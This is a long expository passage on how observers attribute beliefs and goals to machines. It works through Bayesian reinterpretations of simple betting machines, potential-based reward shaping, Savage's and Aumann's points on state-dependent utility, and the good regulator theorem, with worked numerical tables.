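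The Beta interpretation and the pulled-back one, with biases of 0.75 and 0.25 and even starting odds, lead to very different expectations.

| Counts (pluses, minuses) | Probability of a plus, unknown bias | Probability of a plus, two possible biases |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.800 | 0.732 |
| (103, 100) | 0.507 | 0.732 |
| (1003, 1000) | 0.501 | 0.732 |
| (100, 103) | 0.493 | 0.268 |

At (103, 100), the Beta distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.035. A bias of 0.75 is about seven standard deviations from the mean, so on this interpretation the machine has all but ruled it out. Under the pulled-back interpretation, the same state represents 96% confidence that the bias is 0.75.

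Many people would find the pulled-back interpretation perverse here. A machine that reaches (103, 100) from (1, 1) has received 102 pluses and 99 minuses, and a fair coin is about 700 billion times as likely to produce that sequence as a coin with a bias of 0.75. But the two-coin model doesn't include a fair coin. Bayes' rule can only move probability between the model's two hypotheses, so no evidence can lower the probability of both.

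There are other options too, because an observer can start with any prior distribution over the coin's bias. The probability of a sequence of independent flips depends only on the numbers of pluses and minuses, so the posterior will always be a function of the two counts. For instance, an observer whose prior gives even odds to biases of 0.99 and 0.01 will interpret the machine at (103, 100) as expecting a plus with probability 0.99.

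A similar choice remains even if the observer has to use the machine's real environment. In their later work on regulation, Virgo and colleagues take as given the environment and a "good set", which contains the joint states of machine and environment that the machine is supposed to maintain. Before attributing beliefs, the observer must pick a regulating set, a part of the good set that the machine and environment never leave once in it. There may be many regulating sets, and different choices lead to different beliefs, which are again sets of possibilities. Suppose a heater keeps a room warm whether the window is open or shut, and the window never moves. One regulating set includes only states in which the window is shut, so the heater counts as believing that it is shut. Another also includes states in which the window is open, so the heater counts as having no belief about the window's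 position.

### A different world

In all the two-coin interpretations, the hidden state is a coin that never changes. When the hidden state can change, the observer also has to decide what changes it. Biehl and Virgo's belief condition lets an observer attribute actions to a machine that has no outputs, though they point out that such actions exist only in the interpretation. For example, we can interpret the difference machine as certain that a hidden number equals k. In one model, the number goes up and down with the inputs by itself. In another, the machine sets it at every step through an imagined action. The beliefs about the number are identical, but the machine controls the number only in the second model. The definition of a POMDP solver removes some of this freedom by requiring the actions to be the machine's actual outputs.

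The observer can make a more radical change in Sondik's problem, where the machine's state m is the probability that the hidden state is 1. The observer can change how the hidden state moves and which inputs it produces without changing the machine's update formulas. This construction is not in Biehl and Virgo's paper, but it follows from the form of Bayes' rule.

The observer begins by choosing a positive weight f(h) for each hidden state. The new beliefs are the old ones multiplied by these weights and rescaled to add up to one:

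ψ\*(m)(h) = f(h) ψ(m)(h) / Z(m), where Z(m) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(m)(h).

The new model is

κ\*(h′, i | h, a) = c(i, a) f(h′) κ(h′, i | h, a) / f(h).

The factors c(i, a) ensure that the probabilities from each hidden state add up to one. They are unrelated to the starting odds c of the difference machine. We can check the belief condition in four steps:

1. In the numerator of Bayes' rule, the new belief contributes a factor f(h)/Z(m) to each old term, and the new model contributes c(i, a) f(h′)/f(h).
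2. The two occurrences of f(h) cancel. The new numerator is therefore the old one multiplied by c(i, a) f(h′)/Z(m).
3. The old numerator is proportional to ψ(m′)(h′), where m′ is the machine's next state, because the original interpretation is consistent.
4. The new posterior is therefore proportional to f(h′) ψ(m′)(h′). After rescaling, this is ψ\*(m′), the new belief assigned to m′.

It remains to find the factors. For every hidden state h and action a, they must satisfy

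Σᵢ c(i, a) Σₕ′ f(h′) κ(h′, i | h, a) = f(h).

Sondik's problem has two hidden states and two inputs, so there are two equations and two unknowns for each action. With f(1) = 1.05 and f(2) = 1, the equations for action 1 are

0.522 c(1, 1) + 0.488 c(2, 1) = 1.05,
0.405 c(1, 1) + 0.620 c(2, 1) = 1.

The solution is about 1.294 for input 1 and 0.768 for input 2. For action 2, the factors are about 1.326 and 0.450. All four are positive, so κ\* is a valid model. As in the original model, the input depends only on the action and the state the world arrives in.

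| Action | Hidden state | Chance of moving from this state to state 1: original | Reweighted | Chance of input 1 on arriving in this state: original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 17.5% | 20% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 45.8% | 60% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 61.9% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 52.0% | 40% | 66.3% |

At m = 0, the machine outputs 1, and both interpretations make it certain that the hidden state is 2. The probability that the next input is 1 is 40% in the original world and 52% in the reweighted world, so under the reweighted interpretation the machine regards input 1 as more likely than not. If that input arrives, the machine moves to m = 0.25 as before. The original interpretation assigns this state a 25% belief in hidden state 1. The reweighted interpretation assigns it about 25.9%, which matches the result of Bayes' rule in the reweighted world.

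Extreme weights make some of the factors negative, so in this problem f(1)/f(2) must lie between about 0.870 and 1.092. Within that range, the belief about the hidden state changes by at most four percentage points, but the expectations about inputs change far more. At m = 0, the probability of input 1 can be anything from about 7% to about 63%. When the machine's output is 2, the machine can be interpreted as almost certain that the next input will be 1 or almost certain that it will be 2, depending on the weights.

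The small difference in beliefs is nevertheless essential, because all the ambiguity in this case comes from the choice of interpretation map. For each input and action, the machine's update formula determines the model up to a common factor, c(i, a). If the observer leaves the beliefs unchanged by setting both weights to 1, the two equations force both factors to be 1. Someone who insists that m is exactly the probability of hidden state 1, in a world with two hidden states, can therefore use only the original model.

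The amount of freedom depends on the problem. If there are more inputs than hidden states, the equations don't determine all the unknowns, so an observer can usually change the probabilities of the inputs without changing any belief about the hidden state. If there are fewer inputs than hidden states, the equations have no solution for most choices of weights. If the hidden state never changes, f(h′) and f(h) cancel, so the model need not change. Reweighting then alters only the prior odds, as when we change the starting odds of the difference machine.

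The reweighted interpretation of Sondik's machine still needs a reward, and a constant one satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition. A constant reward makes every action equally good, and no two values of m carry the same belief, so π can always choose the machine's actual output. This interpretation gives the machine a full set of beliefs about a different world but no preference between outcomes. It doesn't show whether the same outputs would be optimal in that world under a reward that distinguishes between actions.

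## How far the attributed goals can differ, and how they trade against beliefs

A constant reward fits every machine that has a consistent interpretation, not only the reweighted version of Sondik's. It makes every policy equally good, so the action condition requires only that machine states with the same belief have the same output. Any consistent interpretation already meets this requirement. An observer can therefore keep the attributed beliefs and replace the attributed goal with complete indifference.

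We could exclude this by requiring the machine's output to be strictly better than the alternatives in every state, but that wouldn't make the goal unique. In the two-coin interpretation of the box, suppose a correct bet on tails earns one unit and a correct bet on heads earns u units. When the counts are level, heads and tails are equally likely, so the box's bet on heads is strictly better if u is above 1. When tails is one ahead, the next flip lands heads with probability 3/8, so the box's bet on tails is strictly better if u is below 5/3. Every value of u between 1 and 5/3 fits all the box's bets. Every discount factor fits them too, because a bet has no later consequences, so we can't infer from the box's behaviour how patient it is.

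### Potential shaping

Another change to the reward preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. The observer chooses a number Φ(h), called a potential, for each hidden state, and replaces the reward with

r′(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ Σₕ′ κ(h′ | h, a) Φ(h′) − Φ(h).

Here κ(h′ | h, a) is the probability of moving to h′, added up over all inputs. The new reward includes a charge of Φ(h) for being in the present state and a discounted payment of Φ(h′) for the next one. (If a potential is negative, its charge is a payment and its payment is a charge.)

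Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change as a form of reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to make a problem easier to learn. They proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Their result concerns decision makers who can see the state, but the proof also works when the state is hidden:

1. Take any sequence of hidden states h₁, h₂, h₃, and so on. On average, shaping adds γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁) at the first step and γ(γΦ(h₃) − Φ(h₂)) at the second.
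2. The payment γΦ(h₂) at the first step cancels the charge at the second. The same happens at each later step, so after T steps the additions come to γᵀΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(h₁), where hₜ₊₁ is the state after step T.
3. If the potentials are bounded, as they must be when there are finitely many hidden states, the first term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(h₁) remains.
4. Starting from belief b, every policy's expected total therefore changes by −Σₕ b(h)Φ(h). This amount doesn't depend on the policy, so the ranking stays the same.

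In Sondik's problem, shaping can reverse which hidden state gives the higher reward. The printed figures are costs, so the rewards below have the opposite signs. The discount factor is 0.9, as in Hansen's version of the problem, and the potential is −10 for hidden state 1 and 0 for hidden state 2.

| Action | Hidden state | Original reward | Change from shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
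| 1 | 1 | −4 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −3.6 | −0.6 |

For example, the first change is 10 − 0.9 × 1/5 × 10 = 8.2, because action 1 keeps the world in state 1 with probability 1/5. Whichever action the machine takes, hidden state 2 gives more reward under the original reward function, and hidden state 1 gives more under the shaped one. The order of the long-run values also reverses. With the switch point corrected to about 0.164, a machine can originally expect a discounted total of about 15.4 if it is certain of state 1 and 19.4 if it is certain of state 2. After shaping, the totals are about 25.4 and 19.4. Shaping does not change the optimal outputs.

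The size of the potential needed to reverse the order of the two states' rewards depends on the transition probabilities. In Hansen's version, action 1 keeps the world in state 1 with probability 0.8. The same potential then gives action 1 a reward of −1.2 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2, so the reward is still higher in state 2. A potential of −20 for state 1 reverses the order in both versions.

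The column of changes could itself serve as a complete reward. Because it comes from shaping a reward of zero, every policy is equally good under it, even though it seems to strongly favour hidden state 1. Every policy earns a total of 10 if the world starts in state 1 and nothing if it starts in state 2. So even if a machine's reward favours one hidden state, we can't infer that the machine would try to bring that state about.

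The hidden state can also be fixed, like the coin in the bag. Shaping then adds a constant to the reward at every step, which depends on the coin but not on the bet. An observer can interpret the box as hoping for the heads-favouring coin, dreading it or not caring. Whether these are different goals depends on whether a goal includes preferences between situations that the agent can't choose between. People have such preferences, such as when they hope for good weather. If only choices count, all the shaped rewards represent the same goal.

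Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain why added rewards should come from potentials, starting with the case without discounting. Suppose an agent can go round a cycle of states. If the added rewards around the cycle sum to more than zero, repeating it may become worthwhile, although the original problem gave no reason to do so. Potentials rule this out because the rewards they add around any cycle sum to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward doesn't come from a potential, it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and original rewards.

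Despite this converse, changes other than shaping and rescaling can preserve the best policy for a particular machine. Changing u within its range does so, though it can change the ranking of the other policies. With level counts, always betting on heads is as good as always betting on tails if u is 1, but better if u is 1.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

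### One bettor with many characters

So far the beliefs have stayed fixed. If the observer can choose both beliefs and rewards, a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Somebody who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet.

We give the difference machine two outputs, "bet" and "pass". It bets when k is 2 or more and passes otherwise. We interpret a bet as a wager that the coin is the plus-favouring one. The wager gains G if correct and loses L if wrong, and passing earns nothing. Neither output affects the coin or the inputs, so the best action is the one with the higher immediate expected reward. If O(k) is the odds that the coin is the plus-favouring one, betting is optimal when O(k) is at least L/G.

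The machine passes at k = 1 and bets at k = 2, so L/G must lie between O(1) and O(2). With even prior odds, O(1) is p/(1 − p) and O(2) is its square, where p is the bias of the plus-favouring coin.

| Bias p | Confidence at k = 1, where it passes | Confidence at k = 2, where it bets | Possible values of L/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 1.5 to 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% | 3 to 9 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 9 to 81 |

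In the first row, the machine has weak evidence and bets when it is only moderately confident, because a loss matters about twice as much as a gain. In the last row, it has strong evidence but is so averse to losing that it turns down a wager it is 90% sure to win. Both descriptions fit exactly the same outputs. Any ratio R above 1 fits them too, because the observer can choose p so that p/(1 − p) lies between √R and R.

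The observer can even set the gain and the loss equal by changing the prior odds. With p = 0.6 and prior odds of 1 to 2 for the plus-favouring coin, the odds are 0.75 at k = 1 and 1.125 at k = 2. Under this interpretation, the machine waits for a second plus because it initially thought that coin less likely, not because losses matter more to it than gains.

McGregor and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman in support of the same general point. We can't infer someone's preferences from their choices without knowing their beliefs, and we can't infer their beliefs without knowing something about what they value.

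### An exact trade for an unchanging world

When the hidden state never changes, there is a general recipe for trading beliefs against rewards. The observer reweights the beliefs as before, with a positive weight f(h) for each hidden state, and divides the rewards by the same weights:

r\*(h, a) = r(h, a) / f(h).

The weights change only the prior odds, so the new belief in h is again f(h) ψ(m)(h)/Z(m) and the model stays the same. We still need to show that every policy keeps its rank.

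1. Let W(h, σ) be the expected discounted total that a policy σ earns if the hidden state is h. The value of σ in machine state m is then Σₕ ψ(m)(h) W(h, σ).
2. If the hidden state is h now, it is h at every later step. The new reward therefore divides every payment by the same f(h), and the total becomes W(h, σ)/f(h).
3. The new value of σ is Σₕ [f(h) ψ(m)(h)/Z(m)] × [W(h, σ)/f(h)]. The weights cancel, which leaves the old value divided by Z(m).
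4. Z(m) is positive and doesn't depend on σ, so the ranking of policies in machine state m is unchanged.

Suppose the betting machine starts with even odds, p = 0.75, a gain of 1 and a loss of 5. If the plus-favouring coin gets a weight of 4 and the other coin a weight of 1, the odds rise from 3 to 12 at k = 1 and from 9 to 36 at k = 2. The gain falls to 1/4, so L/G rises from 5 to 20, which still lies between the odds at k = 1, where the machine passes, and the odds at k = 2, where it bets. The attributed confidence at k = 2 rises from 90% to about 97%, but wins matter only a quarter as much.

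This trade can't change how strongly the machine responds to evidence. A plus multiplies the odds by three both before and after the trade, whatever the weights. To get from p = 0.6 to p = 0.9, the observer has to change the model as well. The trade also can't turn certainty into doubt, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by a positive weight.

### When the hidden state changes

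The proof fails if the hidden state can change, because the machine may then collect rewards in several hidden states with different weights. Dividing each reward by the weight of the state where it is collected then no longer divides the total by the weight of the starting state.

Suppose a fruit is unripe today and will certainly be ripe tomorrow. A machine knows this and can pick the fruit today for a reward of 3 or tomorrow for a reward of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6, so the machine should wait. Now give the unripe state a weight of 1 and the ripe state a weight of 2. The machine is certain of the hidden state on both days, so the weights leave its beliefs unchanged. But the reward for picking ripe fruit falls to 2, so waiting is worth only 1.8 and the machine should pick the fruit today.

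An observer can sometimes repair the proof by also changing the model, replacing κ(h′, i | h, a) with f(h′)κ(h′, i | h, a)/f(h). Along any path of hidden states, the weights f then cancel except at the two ends. The last weight cancels against the division of the reward there, and the first cancels against the belief. The new probabilities add up to one only if the average weight after every action equals the present weight. A hidden state that never changes satisfies this condition automatically. In Sondik's problem, only equal weights satisfy it, because action 1 in state 1 requires 0.2f(1) + 0.8f(2) = f(1).

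A reward may still fit even though the proof fails. The earlier reweighting of Sondik's problem, with weights of 1.05 and 1, changed the expected inputs but was paired only with a constant reward. If we keep the corrected switch point of about 0.164 and raise the reward for action 2 in hidden state 2 from 3 to about 3.7, solving the equation for V in the reweighted world puts the switch at the same machine state as in the original world. The same machine is therefore optimal in two different worlds, with a different, non-constant reward in each. The value 3.7 did not come from a general formula, and nothing here shows that a suitable reward exists for every reweighting.

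### What decision theorists hold fixed

Decision theorists have studied the same trade in people's preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considered preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks acts by expected utility,

Σₛ P(s) u(x(s)),

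where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(x(s)) is the utility of the consequence x(s) that the act has in that state. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. Savage's theorem makes the probabilities unique and the utilities unique up to a choice of unit and zero point, which is the same harmless freedom as replacing r with c·r + d.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the theorem to two earlier lines of work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined subjective probability through betting, in effect taking the value of money as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a utility function from preferences between lotteries with given probabilities. Savage instead derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

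To do so, he needs the utility of a consequence to be the same in every state. His axioms require a person to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but they don't require the difference between two consequences to matter equally in every state. That second requirement comes from the form of the representation, where u depends only on the consequence. If utility may also depend on the state, we can multiply P(s) by f(s) and divide the utilities in state s by f(s), and all the expected utilities keep their order. This is the same trade between beliefs and goals as for an unchanging hidden state, applied to a single choice.

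*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) objects that the assumption is often false of people. In its example, a man's beloved wife needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin. He may prefer to bet on her survival because the money would mean little to him without her. Suppose he gives her a 40% chance and would value the money twice as much if she lived. The bet on her survival is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the bet on the coin is worth half of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.7. He therefore bets on her survival even though he thinks she will probably die. An observer who assumed that he valued money equally either way would conclude from his betting odds that he gave her a 57% chance.

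Preferences don't show which prize has a constant value, so they can't settle the probabilities even if such a prize exists. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, and an investor is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. This indifference fits two descriptions of the investor's beliefs and utilities. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the investor gives each case a probability of 1/2. If a yen has the same utility in both, the investor gives the first case a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 equals 0.4 × 150.

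*State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016; first appeared in 1990) treats such cases as equivalent representations that take different acts as constant. Savage had attributed the phenomenon to the use of a "small world", a simplified description of the decision. Schervish and colleagues show that the small-world problem is another instance of choosing which acts to treat as constant.

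They also prove that a unique state-dependent utility can be recovered if people have preferences over a new kind of hypothetical act, where an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, suppose we ask the husband to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether his wife lives. Would he rather receive $100 if she lives or $100 if she dies? Both outcomes are now equally likely, so his answer shows in which case the money matters more to him. The betting machine can't answer such a question, because it can only bet or pass on the coin it has, not express a preference about which coin it should have been given.

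The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) that an observer can also change the form of the representation, even if utilities don't depend on the state. For example, we could replace every probability P with b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and rank acts by adding up (b − 1)u instead of Pu. The ranking is identical, although b is not a probability. Savage's theorem therefore shows that someone's preferences can be represented with probabilities, but not that the person's degrees of belief are probabilities. Biehl and Virgo's definition settles this point for their machines by stipulating that beliefs are probability distributions and that optimal actions maximise expected reward, but beliefs can still be traded against rewards.

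McGregor and colleagues compare these theorems with their own result about teleo-environments. They observe that the classical representations are unique up to fairly simple transformations, while the teleo-environments that specify a single behaviour can be "of very different character". This is partly because the classical theorist starts with far more information. Savage specifies the states and consequences in advance and assumes preferences between all possible acts, including acts that nobody will ever be offered. Someone interpreting a machine has only its inputs, its outputs and perhaps its internal states, and has to invent the hidden world. From an output, they can infer at most that the chosen action is no worse than the other available actions in that world, not how those others rank.

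A teleo-environment combines the imagined world with the success signal, so an observer who varies the goal also varies the world. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer a reward from behaviour and usually know the environment. They note that the problem is famously underspecified even then. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* reports that combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity.

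## The view that the interpretation is the observer's choice

One response to this ambiguity is to accept that a machine has beliefs and goals only under an interpretation, and that an observer who wants to describe it as an agent must choose one. The researchers who developed the formal definitions hold this view and built it into them. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP that it solves, so the question "What does the box believe?" is incomplete unless it specifies an interpretation. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train may be moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and neither is her real speed. At five heads and three tails, the box is 90% confident about a coin under one interpretation and certain about a pair of hidden counts under another.

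On this view, whether an interpretation fits a machine is a matter of fact, but the observer chooses which of the fitting interpretations to adopt. Virgo and colleagues call the question of fit empirical in principle, because someone could measure how the machine's states change. No measurement of the machine's internal dynamics can settle the choice among interpretations that fit. An observer can still be wrong, for example by interpreting the difference machine as learning an unknown bias from a flat prior. In their later work on regulation, Virgo and colleagues say that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

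### "As-if" agency

Simon McGregor's earlier work on "as-if" agency explicitly treats agency as relative in the same way. In the definition that McGregor and colleagues quote from it, a system is an as-if agent with respect to a theory of rationality R and cognitive parameters C if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that R recommends, given C. For instance, R could be the maximisation of expected reward, and C could specify the beliefs and rewards. A system can be an as-if agent with respect to many pairs of R and C.

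The approach leaves open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. Some writers on artificial intelligence count even thermostats as agents, while the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that thermostats merely behave like agents in some ways. Both sides can use a theory of what those ways are.

McGregor and colleagues regard non-uniqueness as a strength of their approach. Taking Dennett's intentional stance is already optional, and they think an observer who takes it may also have a choice about how to apply it. A framework that allows several attributions captures this second choice. They contrast their approach, in which they consider all the possible attributions, with work on the free energy principle, which tends to look for a single privileged belief state.

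Non-uniqueness is a strength only if no single interpretation is correct, so this argument will not persuade someone who thinks that a system has one true set of beliefs. That person will consider a theory that allows many answers incomplete.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a related view from within reinforcement learning. They argue that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

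- where the system's boundary lies;
- which causal variables we use to decide whether the system is the source of its actions;
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. When a person feels her way with a stick, the agent could be the person alone or the person and the stick together. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle. These examples show that some choice of frame is necessary, but not that every choice is equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they have not yet formally defined a frame.

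### The good regulator theorem

The observer's role is clearest in a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something within acceptable limits. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By "model" they meant, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system. They concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model.

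Virgo and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Researchers in artificial life have also produced many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues therefore replace the idea of being a model with the idea of having one, and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator.

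Their theorem concerns a deterministic machine connected to a deterministic environment. At each step, the machine in state m produces the output ω(m). The environment moves from its state y to a new state y′ and sends back an input, and the machine then moves to its next state, m′. The observer chooses a good set, G, of the pairs (m, y) that count as acceptable. If the task is to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, G contains every pair in which the room's temperature is in that range. If an organism has to regulate its own temperature, G restricts m instead.

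The machine is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, R, that meets three conditions:

- R contains at least one pair.
- If the machine and environment are in R now, they will be in R at the next step.
- Every pair in R is also in G.

A machine that starts in R will therefore succeed forever, though it may fail if it starts elsewhere. The observer uses R to attribute beliefs and G to attribute a goal:

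ψ(m) = all y for which (m, y) is in R,
φ(m) = all y for which (m, y) is in G.

In state m, the machine believes that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(m), and its goal is met if the environment is in one of the states in φ(m). Updating a belief means working out which environment states could follow, given the output and the input. The belief assigned to the machine's next state must include all of these. It may also include others, which Virgo and colleagues describe as forgetting.

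The theorem states that R meets the three conditions exactly when the beliefs update consistently, at least one machine state has a belief that allows some possibility, and the machine believes in every state that its goal is met. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

1. Suppose that the machine and environment never leave R, and take any y in ψ(m). The pair (m, y) is in R, so the next pair (m′, y′) is too, and y′ is therefore in ψ(m′). This is what consistent updating requires. The same reasoning works in reverse.
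2. R contains a pair exactly when some ψ(m) contains an environment state.
3. Every pair in R is in G exactly when ψ(m) lies inside φ(m) for every m.

For example, suppose that a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees. It rises by one degree at each step when the heating is on and falls by one when it is off. A thermostat then turns the heating off if the new temperature is at least 21, and on otherwise. If the room starts at 20 with the heating on, it alternates between 21 and 20 forever. The good set again runs from 19 to 25. Two of the possible regulating sets give these beliefs:

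| Thermostat's state | Belief from the smallest regulating set | Belief from the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | The room is at exactly 20 | The room is between 19 and 24 |
| Heating off | The room is at exactly 21 | The room is between 20 and 25 |

Both columns update consistently. In the second column, suppose the heating is off and the input shows that the new temperature is below 21. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is now at 19 or 20. The thermostat turns the heating on, and its new belief is that the room is between 19 and 24. This belief includes both possibilities, but also others that a perfect reasoner would have ruled out.

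As with the heater and the window, the choice of regulating set changes the belief. But no regulating set assigns the same belief to both states. If one did, the lowest temperature in that belief would be possible with the heating off, and the room would cool below it at the next step. So anyone who interprets this thermostat through a regulating set must attribute a belief that changes when the heating goes on or off.

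A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes and is always the whole of R, however complicated the environment is. The theorem still applies to it, but Virgo and colleagues don't think we should necessarily take the resulting interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in, and whose attributed beliefs would reflect real knowledge of the case. Many of the agents from artificial life lie between the two. They no longer count as counterexamples because the theorem allows a good regulator's model to be trivial.

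This makes the theorem more general but less informative than Conant and Ashby's claim. If even a doorstop has a model, we learn little about how a regulator works from knowing that it has one, and Virgo and colleagues do not conclude that designers should begin by building a model. They also say the belief and goal maps are just R and G "in disguise". The theorem restates a fact about the machine's dynamics in terms of belief, without adding anything to the machine.

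### One behaviour, two ways of updating

The observer can sometimes also choose how the attributed beliefs change. A teleo-environment that fits a system now will still fit after the next step if we update it on the latest input and output and on success not having occurred yet. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. Filtering means tracking a changing hidden state through repeated Bayesian updates, and it is value-laden because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

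McGregor and colleagues prove the result by splitting the probability of ever succeeding into the probability of succeeding at this step and the probability of first succeeding later. The system's later behaviour affects only the second part. If its behaviour after some input were not the best one for the case where it hasn't yet succeeded, replacing it with a better continuation would raise the total, so the original behaviour would not have been optimal.

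In the earlier example, a system that has succeeded at the first step is in environment X, where output A brings success, and one that has failed is in environment Y, where output B brings success. We can describe the system's position at the second step in three ways.

| Attribution at the second step | Belief | Chance of success from A | Chance of success from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, ordinary Bayes | 90% X, 10% Y | 0.9 | 0.1 |
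| Original environment, value-laden filtering | Certainly Y | 0 | 1 |
| Truncated environment, ordinary Bayes | 90% X, 10% Y | 0 | 0.1 |

The first description wrongly favours A, and the second corrects this by excluding X.

The third uses what McGregor and colleagues call single-success truncation. The observer changes the attributed environment so that no success can follow the first, but leaves the inputs unchanged. Every behaviour keeps its probability of succeeding at least once, so the same behaviours are optimal. Ordinary Bayesian updating now works, because the cases where the system has already succeeded add nothing to any output's chance of success. An observer can truncate any attribution that fits a system.

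B is the best action in both of the last two rows, but the attributed beliefs are very different. In one, the system is certain that it is in Y, and in the other it thinks it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. We can't tell from the system's behaviour which is right.

The companion paper gives an example that continues indefinitely. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success, but a wrong output removes all later chances. Output 0 is right until the first success, and output 1 is right afterwards. A system that always outputs 0 is certain to succeed eventually. After one step, however, ordinary Bayesian updating in the original environment gives a probability of 3/4 that the first success has already happened. On this basis, always choosing 0 from now on has a 13/16 chance of producing a success, and always choosing 1 has a 15/16 chance. A system that switched to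 1 for this reason would reduce its overall chance of ever succeeding from 1 to 15/16.

These results assume that the system could follow the spliced behaviour, which may require memory. A driver who can't remember passing a junction does best by turning off with probability 1/2 at each one. Once he has passed the first junction, the best action under the updated attribution is to turn off for certain, but he still does so only half the time. His behaviour is optimal among drivers without memory for the original problem, but not for the updated one. McGregor and colleagues therefore can't guarantee consistent updating for every system with limited memory.

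### Explaining or redescribing

The interpretation an observer chooses may not explain anything, since an interpretation can fit a machine without helping anyone predict its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues reply that describing a mechanism and describing beliefs and goals are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses about it.

Some interpretations do seem to explain a machine's success. Suppose the box does well at betting on a coin from the two-coin bag. Under the two-coin interpretation, the box works out which coin it has and bets on the side that coin favours, so in the long run it wins about three bets in four. Under the self-copy interpretation, the box just wants to output whatever it outputs, which would be equally true of a box that lost most of its bets. Both interpretations fit the box, so an interpretation can fit a machine without explaining its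 success.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that an observer can always interpret a deterministic system as believing that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They suspect that this will rarely, if ever, be a fruitful way to explain a real agent's behaviour.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a critic who accepts that it may be useful to talk as if AI systems were intentional agents, but thinks they are really just mechanistic devices. It replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of such talk is at least good evidence that the systems really are agents. The evidence would be stronger if we couldn't explain their behaviour without it.

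This reply doesn't justify every consistent interpretation, because many are useless. It also gives no way to choose between equally useful ones. The value-laden and truncated attributions lead to the same predictions, so their usefulness might be evidence that the system has a goal, but not that it believes it is in X.

These attributions also leave out some features of human thought. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't distinguish the two beliefs, because both describe the same state of the world. They think such differences matter for explaining delays and errors in an agent's behaviour.

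### When two observers disagree

Suppose one observer says the thermostat knows the exact temperature, and another says it has only a vague idea. On this view they don't contradict each other, because each is describing the thermostat together with a different regulating set. They can check each other's calculations, but if both interpretations fit, they have nothing left to argue about regarding the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say that asking which interpretation is correct either makes no sense or is a question about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention.

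That answer is easier to accept for a thermostat than for an agent whose future choices matter to us. The machine that bets when k is 2 or more fits both of these descriptions:

- The plus-favouring coin has a bias of 0.6, and a loss matters 2.2 times as much as a gain.
- The plus-favouring coin has a bias of 0.9, and a loss matters 20 times as much as a gain.

Suppose an agent with the same beliefs and values faces a wager with the same gain but half the loss. Under the first description, the odds at k = 1 are 1.5, above the new threshold of 1.1, so the agent should bet. Under the second, they are 9, below the new threshold of 10, so it should pass. The two observers agree about everything the existing machine will ever do, but they would give an engineer different instructions for extending it. If the interpretation is only a choice, neither observer can claim to know what the machine "would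 have wanted".

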